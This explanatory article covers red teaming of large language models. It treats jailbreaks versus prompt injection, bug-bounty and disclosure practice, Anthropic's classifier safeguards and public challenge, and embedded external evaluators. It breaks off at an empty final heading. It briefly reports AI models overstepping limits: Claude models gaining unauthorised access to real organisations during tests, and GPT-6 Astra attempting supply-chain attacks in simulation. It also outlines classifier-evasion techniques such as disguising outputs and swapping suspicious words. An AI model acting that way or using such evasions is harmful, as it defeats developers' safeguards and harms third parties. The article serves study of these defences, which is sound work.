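# Red teaming of large language models and the treatment of jailbreaks in bug-bounty programmes

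## What red teaming, jailbreaks and bug bounties are

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its failures before someone malicious does. The attackers may work with the owner's consent or independently. When the target is a large language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text, like those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini), they mostly try to make it produce something its developer has tried to prevent, such as instructions for a weapon or working malware. An input that gets a model to do this is a jailbreak. A bug bounty is a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws within its published scope. Software companies have run bug bounties since the 1990s and AI developers now run them too, but most exclude jailbreaks. The argument over that choice depends on how developers protect a model and how the software industry handles flaws reported by outsiders.

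### The layers around a model

A model learns from text that includes a lot of dangerous material, so developers add safeguards. Anthropic uses four kinds for its Claude Fable 5 model: safety training, classifiers, access controls and offline monitoring.

Safety training, often called refusal training, changes the model itself. The developer trains the model on examples of requests it should decline, or rewards it for declining them, until it usually does. This produces a strong tendency to refuse, spread over billions of learned numbers, but no line of code that forbids a particular topic. A request phrased in a way the training did not cover can therefore still get an answer.

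A classifier is a separate AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks those it judges dangerous. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic changed its version. The earlier design used separate classifiers for the user's request and the model's answer, and red teamers got past it by making the request and the answer each look harmless on its own. The newer design checks the answer together with the request, in small batches while the model is still writing. Running a large classifier over every conversation takes a lot of compute, so the team first runs a "linear probe", which needs very little. The probe takes a weighted sum of numbers the model has already computed internally and turns it into a probability of harm. Only the conversations it flags go on to the stronger classifier.

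This system flagged 0.05% of exchanges in real traffic, while the previous generation refused 0.38%. Cunningham and colleagues also report that in more than 1,700 hours of red teaming, nobody found a jailbreak that drew answers to all eight test questions as detailed as an unprotected model's. The developer ran these tests itself, and all eight questions concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Expert red teamers working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version of the system, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

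Classifiers also block harmless requests, sometimes by design. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company sets its cybersecurity classifiers to block some requests that are probably benign, a "safety margin", so that fewer dangerous ones get through. Fable 5 has a wider margin than any earlier Anthropic model. When a classifier blocks a request, a less capable model, Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user is notified.

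Account and access controls determine who can use which products. Anthropic sells Fable 5 to the general public, for example, but only a limited group of approved organisations can use Mythos 5, which runs on the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. In monitoring, staff and automated tools review past conversations for patterns of misuse. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days for this purpose, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*.

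Anthropic uses these layers together because it expects each to fail sometimes. In the same statement, it says that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably not possible at present for any developer, and that the realistic aim is to ensure that jailbreaks are either narrow or take a lot of resources to find. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, since it was objecting to a government order at the time, but Cunningham and colleagues had written months earlier that no defence is perfectly robust.

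### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

In an invented example, a supermarket forbids its recipe assistant to discuss desserts. One customer finds a narrow jailbreak, a wording that gets the assistant to explain lemon tart but fails for every other dessert, so it unlocks only one specific behaviour. Another customer finds a universal jailbreak, a paragraph that gets full answers about any dessert when pasted in front of the question.

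Anthropic also calls some jailbreaks "minor" because they unblock only material in the safety margin, which is blocked as a precaution. If the supermarket had also blocked fruit salad to be safe, a trick that unblocked only fruit salad would be minor.

Definitions of a universal jailbreak differ in how widely the technique must work. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* describes a technique that reliably gets rule-breaking answers "regardless of the input prompt". Cunningham and colleagues require only that it work consistently on a majority of the test questions in one domain. A technique that worked on most questions about chemical weapons and nothing else would meet this looser definition but not a literal reading of Anthropic's. The definition affects who gets paid, because Anthropic pays for universal jailbreaks and not for narrow ones. In practice, the bounty programme judges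 universality by a fixed set of biological questions that it shows only to accepted participants.

In a prompt injection, an outsider takes control of the user's assistant, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker and gets past the developer's rules. Suppose a third customer asks the recipe assistant to plan a week of dinners from a food blog. The blog's owner has hidden a line in the page telling any AI that reads it to put twelve jars of the owner's chutney in the reader's shopping basket, and the assistant does so. This customer has broken no rule and is the victim. People do mix up the terms. HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other firms, lists prompt injection among jailbreaking strategies in *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. The distinction matters for bounties because taking over a user's assistant looks much more like the flaws security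 teams already handle than a jailbreak does.

### What happens to an ordinary software flaw

Suppose an online shop displays each order at a web address that ends in the order number, and a customer can see someone else's order by changing that number. This is a security vulnerability because it lets a person get around access limits that the system should enforce.

Many organisations publish a vulnerability disclosure policy, which tells outsiders how to report a flaw and what testing the organisation permits, often with a promise not to sue people who test in good faith. A bug bounty adds payment, which a disclosure policy alone does not offer. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, set out to require a disclosure policy of every federal civilian agency while letting each agency decide whether to offer bounties (CISA, 2019), and it still describes a bounty as an optional feature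 (CISA, 2024). Governments continue to promote disclosure policies as the baseline. In July 2026, CISA and the US National Security Agency issued new guidance on them with partners from Japan, the UK and the Netherlands (Jamison, 2026, *CISA, International Partners Issue Guidance on Vulnerability Disclosure Programs*).

Coordinated disclosure follows the report. CERT/CC, a long-established centre that mediates between researchers and vendors, divides the process into phases in *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*. The vendor checks that the report is accurate, ranks it against other work, and develops and tests a fix. Then the vendor and the finder tell the public, and whoever runs the software installs the fix. Both sides usually keep the flaw secret until the announcement, under an embargo, because publishing it before a fix is available gives attackers time to exploit it. CERT/CC warns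 that leaks become more likely as more parties join and time passes, and that other people can find the same flaw independently. Evidence that attackers are already using the flaw is usually a reason to publish sooner.

The CVE Program (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) gives each publicly known flaw a unique identifier, so that people can be sure they are discussing the same one. Log4Shell, a flaw in a logging tool made public in December 2021, is CVE-2021-44228. The non-profit MITRE has maintained the list since 1999, and *CVEs and the NVD Process*, from the US standards agency NIST, explains that MITRE and a network of authorised vendors and researchers assign the identifiers. They can reject a report, and a vendor who thinks a listed flaw is not real can have the entry marked as disputed. IBM's *What is CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures)?* adds two conditions that matter for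 jailbreaks. Engineers must be able to fix the flaw separately from other flaws, and each identifier covers one product, so a similar flaw in five products gets five identifiers. The system is under strain even for ordinary software. In September, Starks (2026), in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*, reported on a plan to improve the quality of entries as their number surges.

A second number, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) score, rates how bad the flaw is from 0 to 10. In current versions, a score of 9.0 or more is critical. NIST's *Vulnerability Metrics* stresses that CVSS measures severity and not risk. NIST supplies only the base score, which reflects fixed features of the flaw and does not account for how many attackers are using it or how much a particular organisation depends on the software. When a vendor announces a flaw but gives no details, NIST assumes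 the worst and scores it 10.

The usual remedy is a patch, a change to the code. In the case of the shop, a programmer adds a few lines that check whether an order belongs to the customer who is logged in. The old trick then fails for every order number, however the attacker words the request, because the check depends on who owns the order. The programmer can confirm this by trying the trick again, and can test that the shop's other functions still work. Software that customers run themselves stays exposed until they install the patch. Anthropic concedes in a footnote to *Redeploying Fable 5* that software vulnerabilities are generally easier to find and patch than jailbreaks.

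### From war games to chatbots

The term "red teaming" comes from the military. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces it to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. During the Cold War the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which red represented the Soviet Union, and *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) dates the US military's formal use of "red team" to as early as the 1960s. In the 1980s the National Security Agency used red teams to test classified computer systems, and commercial security firms later adopted the practice. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) recommended it for AI. The term's meaning then broadened with language models. As *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) notes, it increasingly covered provoking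 a model into undesired or incorrect answers as well as testing its security.

The first large published exercise of this newer kind was Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), in which 324 paid crowdworkers talked with an AI assistant and tried to make it "behave badly". At each turn the worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one, which gave the researchers data for training safer models. They collected 38,961 attacks. Models trained with human feedback became harder to attack as they grew larger, while the other types showed no such trend. However, around 50 of the workers produced some 80% of the attacks, and nobody knew whether the workers had the expertise to tell a working recipe for explosives from nonsense. When reviewers re-rated a sample, their agreement on which attacks had succeeded was only poor to fair. Ganguli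 and colleagues also complained that researchers had no shared norms for releasing red-teaming findings.

The practice went public a year later, at the 2023 DEF CON hacker conference in Las Vegas. Over two and a half days, 2,244 people attacked eight models and produced over 17,000 conversations, according to the organisers' summary in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024). Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* lists Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI among the companies that supplied models. The White House helped design the challenge, and Mislove's *Red Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (2023) presented it as proof that outside testing, long familiar in cybersecurity, could work for AI at scale.

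The 2024 event looked more like a bug bounty. *Revisiting AI Red Teaming* (2024), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called it "less flashy and more procedural". *To Err is AI* (2024) describes how a panel from the vendor's safety programme paid cash for reports showing that the documentation of an open model, OLMo, needed correcting, instead of awarding prizes for clever one-off prompts. The models in these early exercises are long out of date, and the work has since become more specialised. Before Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, its own staff, US and UK government bodies and private organisations had spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards.

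### Is a jailbreak a bug?

Jailbreaks fit the practices of software security well in some ways. An outsider finds the jailbreak, the vendor wants to hear about it before it is published, and early publication could help an attacker. CERT/CC defines a vulnerability broadly, as anything that allows the violation of "an explicit or implicit security policy", and a jailbreak could qualify if a developer's rules on use count as such a policy. The definition used for CVE numbers is narrower. NIST's *Vulnerabilities* gives it as a weakness in the logic of software or hardware that harms confidentiality, integrity or availability. Someone who gets a forbidden answer from a model has usually not read another person's data, altered files or taken a service down, and any harm comes later, from what that person does with the answer.

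Most vendors exclude jailbreaks from their bug bounties. Anthropic, however, pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that extracts detailed information on biological threats. Participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement and need the company's consent to publish a jailbreak, even one it has already resolved. Coordinated disclosure, by contrast, is supposed to end with a public account of the flaw. Some people want open reporting channels and legal protection for anyone who tests in good faith, whether or not they are paid.

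In June 2026, by Anthropic's account, the US government put Fable 5 under export controls after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past the model's safeguards, and Anthropic then withdrew the model from all users for nearly three weeks. The company considered the jailbreak minor, but there was no agreed scale for judging its severity. Software security has an established process for a flaw like the one in the online shop. Someone reports it, the vendor fixes it and perhaps pays the reporter, and the details eventually become public. People disagree about whether a jailbreak is a bug in that sense or something else that needs its own rules.

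## Who tests the models, and what access they get

What a tester can find depends on the access the developer gives them. A tester with only the public version of the supermarket's recipe assistant can learn whether customers can get a dessert recipe out of it. Switching off the safeguards also lets the tester learn how good its dessert recipes are, and so how much a jailbreak would matter. A tester with the company's internal records can check whether its monitoring detected last month's attempts. The table shows the usual arrangements, though individual contracts vary a lot.

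| Tester | Who chooses the targets | Who pays | Usual access | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own team | The developer | The developer | Everything, including internal data | The developer |
| Contracted experts | The developer first, then the experts add to the list | The developer | Early versions, sometimes without safeguards | The developer |
| Security firms | The client | The client | Depends on the contract | The client, often through a non-disclosure agreement |
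| Government institutes | The institute, by agreement with the developer | Taxpayers | Early versions, sometimes without safeguards | Both, by agreement |
| Nonprofit evaluators | Both, by negotiation | Varies | Early versions and, since 2026, some internal data | The evaluator, subject to redactions |
| Public contests | The organiser and sponsors | Sponsors | Models with safeguards on | The organiser |
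| Unaffiliated individuals | The individual | Nobody, unless a bounty or prize applies | The public product | The individual, at some risk |

### Developers' own teams

Microsoft set up its AI Red Team in 2018. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products by October 2024. The testers first identify the harm a product could cause, given what it can do and where people will use it, then work backwards to the ways an attacker could cause that harm. A model therefore gets more scrutiny when it summarises patient records than when it is used in a creative writing assistant. The team only finds problems, and the product's engineers fix them.

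Much of this work does not involve jailbreaks. In one operation the team found an ordinary security vulnerability, an outdated component in a video-processing service that could have let an attacker reach internal systems. The engineers updated the component and cut it off from the network. In other operations, testers posed as users in emotional distress to see how a chatbot replied, or gave an image generator the same prompt 50 times to see whether it drew bosses as men and secretaries as women.

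An in-house team can have full access to the model, but its employer decides which findings to publish. Bullwinkel and colleagues present five case studies from those 80-odd operations without naming the products.

### Contracted experts and security firms

OpenAI has brought in outside experts since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. Its own staff make the first decisions about what to test, because they have seen the early results and know what the model is likely to be able to do. The experts then narrow or widen that list. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, describe four levels of access:

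- An early model without safeguards shows what the model could do in the wrong hands, but it is awkward to use and may not show its full abilities.
- An early model with some safeguards lets testers check whether it refuses dangerous requests.
- A nearly finished model with all its technical safeguards is closer to what the public will get, though it may still lack account bans and monitoring.
- The released product has every layer in place, but by then any flaw is already in users' hands.

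Outside experts find things that staff miss. Testers of GPT-4o's speech feature discovered that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked, and OpenAI built a safeguard and a test for it. The testers record each conversation and rate its risk, and OpenAI then decides whether the answer broke an existing policy or a new one is needed. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that early access could give testers an unfair advantage in their own research or business, and that a jailbreak found in an exercise could help criminals if it leaked.

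Security firms do similar work under contract. Gray Swan, a start-up in Pittsburgh, tests models for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind before release. It also runs private contests for these companies, in which vetted participants sign non-disclosure agreements and sometimes attack models that have no safeguards. OpenAI listed another security firm, Pattern Labs, among its outside testers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025). It said it reports such testers' findings "where possible and relevant", so OpenAI decides which findings to report.

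### Government institutes

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are publicly funded and have no product to sell, but they rely on voluntary agreements with developers for access to unreleased models. In the same survey, OpenAI said it had given outside assessors early versions of its o3 model as well as the final candidates for release.

Anthropic went further, according to its account from September 2025. It gave the two institutes versions of its models ranging from completely unprotected to fully protected, along with internal documents on the safeguards and live scores from its classifiers. OpenAI reported the same month that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for the user. Together, the flaws could have let an attacker take over the systems the agent was using. OpenAI fixed them within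 one business day.

Both accounts come from the companies, which had reason to publicise a success, but they show that a government tester can get much more access to the safeguards than a member of the public.

### Public contests and individuals

Gray Swan also runs the Arena, a website where anyone can compete for prize money by attacking AI models. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that participants in the first competition, in September 2024, often broke open models from Chinese labs within minutes. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, but skilled participants could usually break them within about a day.

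In spring 2025, Gray Swan and the UK institute ran a much larger contest on AI agents, models that can take actions such as sending emails or making payments. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports that participants made 1.8 million attempts against 22 agents in 44 scenarios. More than 60,000 attempts, about one in thirty, got an agent to break its rules, for example by accessing data without permission. Although most attempts failed, an attacker can keep trying. When the researchers turned the most effective attacks into a test for 19 models, nearly all of the models broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 attempts. Larger and more capable models were not reliably safer.

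Those models are now old, and Kahn reports that developers have since made theirs substantially harder to break. Gray Swan relaunched the Arena on October 20, 2026 with its largest competition yet, offering $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Participants had to hide instructions in material that an agent would come across during a task, so the sponsors were paying for prompt injections, not jailbreaks. Every model on the public Arena has its safeguards on.

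Developers also hold their own contests, as Anthropic did in early 2025. People who test without an invitation usually have access only to the public product. They choose their own targets and can publish what they like, although the developer may close their accounts if they break its terms of use. Outsiders' findings can still have large effects, as the Amazon researchers' report on Fable 5 did.

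The best performer on the original Arena was a Melbourne lawyer who was good at persuading models to break their rules, but such amateurs may become rarer. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that attacking agents takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot and that fewer people are now both able and willing to do it. The Arena's community has stayed at about 15,000 people, but only because the company has worked to keep them interested. The new version has beginners' challenges and training certificates, and Fredrikson thinks an undergraduate from a non-technical field could still become competent without years of experience.

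### What automated attackers can do

Microsoft's team could not test so many products by hand, so it built PyRIT, a free tool for automated red teaming. The user gives PyRIT a goal, and it produces many variations of an attack, sends them to the target and can use another model to score the answers. A model may answer the same prompt differently each time, so repeating an attack shows how often it works.

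Bullwinkel and colleagues found that automated scoring worked well for simple questions, such as whether an answer contains hate speech. It was less reliable for medicine, cybersecurity and CBRN weapons, where the team needed specialists to judge how dangerous an answer was. People also had to decide which risks were worth testing and recognise kinds of harm that no existing test covered.

Automated attackers have improved since that work. In February 2026 the UK institute published *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, which describes a fully automated attack that found universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's classifiers, although people designed the search and chose its target. Earlier versions of those classifiers had held up well against thousands of hours of human effort. But the attack triggers the classifiers many times while it searches, so a developer that looks for repeated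 blocks across conversations may notice it.

Human and automated testing also improve each other. When outside testers found gaps in DALL-E 3's safeguards, OpenAI had GPT-4 generate many more prompts using theirs as examples, and turned the result into a repeatable test. Ahmad and colleagues expect human testing to get harder, because judging a more capable model's answers takes more expertise.

### The effect on testers

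Red teamers spend their days thinking like attackers and reading what the model produces when an attack works. Ahmad and colleagues warn that this can cause psychological harm and reduce productivity, a risk that is especially worrying for people from marginalised groups. They recommend mental health support, fair pay and informed consent. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that testers must be able to stop when they have had enough.

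Automation can reduce the time people spend reading unpleasant material. But Microsoft still reserves some work for people, including judging whether a chatbot handles a suicidal user well, which may be among the most upsetting tasks. Both companies describe precautions but give no figures on how often testers come to harm. Employees and contractors can at least ask their employer for support, while someone attacking models alone at home may have none.

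### Outsiders inside the companies

Outside evaluators used to get a nearly finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests whether models scheme against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late. A company's staff may use a model long before the public does, and the danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use. Apollo's example is an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The problem arose too early in development for a test of the final version to catch.

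Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In September 2026, Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators ongoing "employee-like access", and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise.

Anthropic announced its arrangement first, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR staff now work in its offices on company equipment, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR publishes its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. However, Anthropic can require redactions within agreed categories of sensitive information, and it decides what falls within them (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

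OpenAI followed on November 16, when *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. They can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. Other terms differ between assessors. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, describes its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce staff approved by OpenAI get six weeks with a handful of models and some internal test results. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but the unredacted report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

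Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the pilot's terms on publication. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

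Most of this new access is for studying whether models act against their developers' intentions during training and internal use. The outsiders with the most access are therefore mostly not testing safeguards against jailbreaks, though Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity group.

### Are the testers independent?

Ahmad and colleagues say that outside testing increases trust by reducing real or perceived conflicts of interest. Critics doubt that it reduces these conflicts enough. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* argued in 2024 that presenting red teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater". The disputes of 2026 have been more specific, focusing on evaluators' ties to the companies and what evaluators can see and publish.

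Anthropic says an evaluator should not hold equity in the company it evaluates. Transluce takes no fee from OpenAI, which pays only for computing power, equipment and workspace. Evaluators can also have non-financial ties to AI companies. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, cites METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit, and that Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and thinks Goodfire's assessment looks a lot like contract work.

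Access has drawn just as much criticism. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). She said employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to staff beyond those it has already approved.

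Two METR reports on Anthropic show how redaction can limit what outside reviewers publish. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review. Anthropic removed nothing, but the reviewers had seen only the company's internal report. In November, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, based on much deeper access. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions.

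Deeper access therefore gave METR better evidence, but readers could check less of it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that this is a poor basis for safety standards because the science is too young to rely on evaluators' private judgement. The counterargument is that publishing some evidence would help competitors or criminals, and that a conclusion without all its evidence is better than none. METR's November report offers some support for the counterargument. According to NPR, the report alarmed people in the field and led to calls for new regulation, which suggests that the redactions did not hide an unwelcome finding.

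### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, and to conduct and document "adversarial testing", which includes red teaming. The duty took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission's power to fine developers was due to follow a year later. A code of practice published in July 2025 sets out one way to comply, and companies that sign it agree to use qualified independent evaluators as well as their own staff. They can skip the independent evaluators if the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if they have searched for suitable evaluators and found none. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, but non-signatories must still comply with the Act.

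The US relies more on promises from developers. A 2023 executive order required developers of the largest models to give the federal government their red-teaming results, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish their approach to catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved, though they can comply by reporting that none were.

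Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in 2026 pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. OpenAI says its work with four assessors is part of keeping that pledge. Mowshowitz criticises the assessors' limited access but notes that the company was not forced to let them in. Anthropic has set itself a deadline of December 15, 2026 to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators, including who would fund them and how to protect their independence.

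## How an exercise is scoped, run and scored

A law can require a developer to have its model red-teamed, but two exercises on the same model can reach opposite results depending on who attacks, which version they attack, what counts as a success and who grades the answers. Most exercises follow roughly the same order. The organisers choose a harm and a type of attacker to imitate, specify the target, write tasks the model should refuse, define success and set rules of conduct. Then people or programs attack the model, graders score its answers, the testers report their findings, the developer fixes what it can, and the testers try again.

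Anthropic's public challenge of February 3 to 10, 2025 illustrates these steps well because the company published its results and several of its mistakes. The challenge tested the first generation of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. The "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules about which content is allowed. In its account of the challenge, Anthropic gives the example that recipes for mustard are allowed and recipes for mustard gas are not. A model wrote large numbers of sample requests and answers for each rule, which Anthropic then had translated, reworded and disguised in the style of known jailbreaks. Anthropic trained two classifiers on these samples, one for requests and one for answers, which could cut an answer off partway.

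### Choosing the harm and the attacker

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares the path to a harmful act to a ladder. Every attacker starts with some rungs, AI may supply a few more, and the rest are still missing. The important measure is how much AI adds for a particular person. A jailbreak that yields what any chemist knows could help a novice a lot but adds almost nothing for a chemist.

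*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the challenge, focuses on a novice attacker who wants to make a CBRN weapon and has no scientific training. Such a person cannot spot a wrong answer, so they need reliable answers as well as detailed help with nearly every step. Anthropic therefore looked for universal jailbreaks and largely ignored narrow ones.

Sharma and colleagues give a simple model of the effect. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer about each step, roughly the rate their best tester achieved, the chance of getting detailed answers about all the steps in a ten-step process is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. This is only an illustration, because the model assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard, and the attacker would still get partial answers about some of the other steps. The model also doesn't apply to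 an expert stuck on a single step, who might need only a narrow jailbreak. The challenge was not designed to test that case.

The attacker's skill and budget matter as much as their goal. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, ran the same automated attacks against four leading models for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). The paper's main results assume an attacker who makes little effort. An expert attacker found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks for some of the models.

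### Fixing the target

Testers can attack the bare model, the whole product or something in between. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, tested several versions of OpenAI's newest model before its release in November 2026. In one task, it asked for help evading the checks that DNA manufacturers use to catch orders for dangerous sequences. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) states that every version with the full set of safeguards refused all of these requests. An early version with the biological classifiers switched off refused only 2.1% of them, whereas earlier OpenAI models had refused them all even without classifiers.

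A test of the finished product alone would have missed this. It mattered because a jailbreak can get past the classifiers and developers sometimes switch them off for trusted customers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) turned off the cybersecurity classifiers for a similar reason in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), to see what the model would attempt if nothing intervened.

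Published rankings sometimes test models under different conditions. For *Toward a safer future* (2026), a safety index of 56 models, Artificial Analysis tested closed models through their developers' own services. It ran open models, whose files anyone can download, on its own machines without classifiers. This fairly reflects what an attacker can access, but a gap between an open and a closed model in the index may come from the classifiers around the closed one rather than from the models themselves.

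In Anthropic's challenge, participants attacked a demonstration version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the new classifiers on. Anthropic made their work easier by leaving out two defences that the real product could have had. It did not investigate people who kept triggering the classifiers, and it did not update the classifiers during the week, so that everyone attacked the same system.

An earlier private bounty on a prototype shows how hard it can be to define the target. One participant appeared to have found a universal jailbreak, but a programming error had let through up to 128 more tokens (words or pieces of words) after the classifier had flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues did not count this against the classifiers. That is reasonable if the aim is to measure the classifiers, but a real attacker would still have received the answer.

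### Writing the tasks and defining success

The challenge had eight levels, each a question about chemical weapons, and a participant had to get a detailed answer to one before moving to the next. The choice of questions strongly affects the result. In the private bounty, which used ten CBRN questions, more than 30 reports got past the safeguards on the easiest question and only four on the hardest. Sharma and colleagues recommend using questions that a real attacker would need answered.

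Deciding what to forbid is harder in cybersecurity, because defenders and attackers do many of the same things. Anthropic sorts requests to Fable 5 into four categories, from prohibited to benign. The company tries to stop the model from finding software flaws only when other widely available models could not find them. A jailbreak that counts as a success today might therefore not count next year, if other models can find the same flaws by then.

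To count as a success, a jailbreak must meet one threshold for how detailed the answers are and another for how many questions it gets answered. Anthropic's private bounty required answers to all ten questions, with at least half the score for detail of answers from a model with no safeguards. For a jailbreak to count as universal, Cunningham and colleagues require answers to only a majority of the questions, and FAR.AI requires answers to more than three quarters.

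These differences can change the announced result. Participants in the private bounty submitted 113 reports. None answered all ten questions in enough detail, so Anthropic announced that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. But nine reports answered more than six questions, and all nine would pass if a majority were enough. If a majority were enough but the answers had to be as detailed as an unprotected model's, none would pass, because no report met that standard on more than five questions.

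A definition of success also has to account for harmless requests, since a model that refuses everything would pass any test of jailbreaks. The prototype in the private bounty would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Anthropic then retrained the classifiers. The new version raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, too small a rise to rule out chance, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Artificial Analysis's index pairs harmful requests with harmless ones on the same subject and scores both, giving more weight to refusing the harmful ones.

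### Rules of conduct

The rules set out what participants may attack and what they may do with their findings. Anthropic asked people in the public challenge to follow its disclosure policy. In the private bounty, it used questions whose answers it judged would not be dangerous in themselves.

Tests of AI agents need stricter rules, because the model being tested can break them too. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reported that Claude models had reached the internet during tests and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. AISI avoided this danger when testing GPT-6 Astra by having other language models simulate the whole scenario, so that none of the model's actions touched a real computer. This makes the test less realistic, since a model might behave differently if it can tell that it is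 in a simulation.

The rules also cover pay. Anthropic's public challenge began with no prizes, and TechRadar's *Anthropic has a new security system it says can stop almost all AI jailbreaks* reported complaints that it was getting volunteers to do its security work. On the third day Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do it with a universal jailbreak.

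### The attack

HackerOne, which ran the challenge with Anthropic, reports 339 participants and more than 300,000 chats. Anthropic puts the total time spent at about 3,700 hours, or about 11 hours per person. A chart in Anthropic's account shows all 339 passing the first level, so the participant count may leave out people who tried but didn't pass it.

Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged that one of the four, a team of two people, had found a universal jailbreak. Another participant's jailbreak was borderline, because it needed a lot of reworking for some questions and passed the last one only when the participant supplied parts of the answer. The other two used different jailbreaks for different levels. The successful methods included disguising the answer so that the output classifier did not recognise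 it, and replacing suspicious words with innocent ones. Anthropic had promised only two prizes but paid all four. The prizes totalled $55,000, or about $15 for each hour that the participants collectively put in.

These results can be summarised in very different ways. About 1.2% of the participants passed every level. Four successes in 300,000 chats is roughly one in 75,000, which sounds much safer but means little, because each winner needed many chats to get through the levels. The classifiers held for five days, but strangers with little money at stake broke them within a week. The exercise therefore showed that the defence could be broken. For a company that wants to know how much work that takes, the 3,700 hours are more useful, although the winners can now do it again in minutes.

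### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

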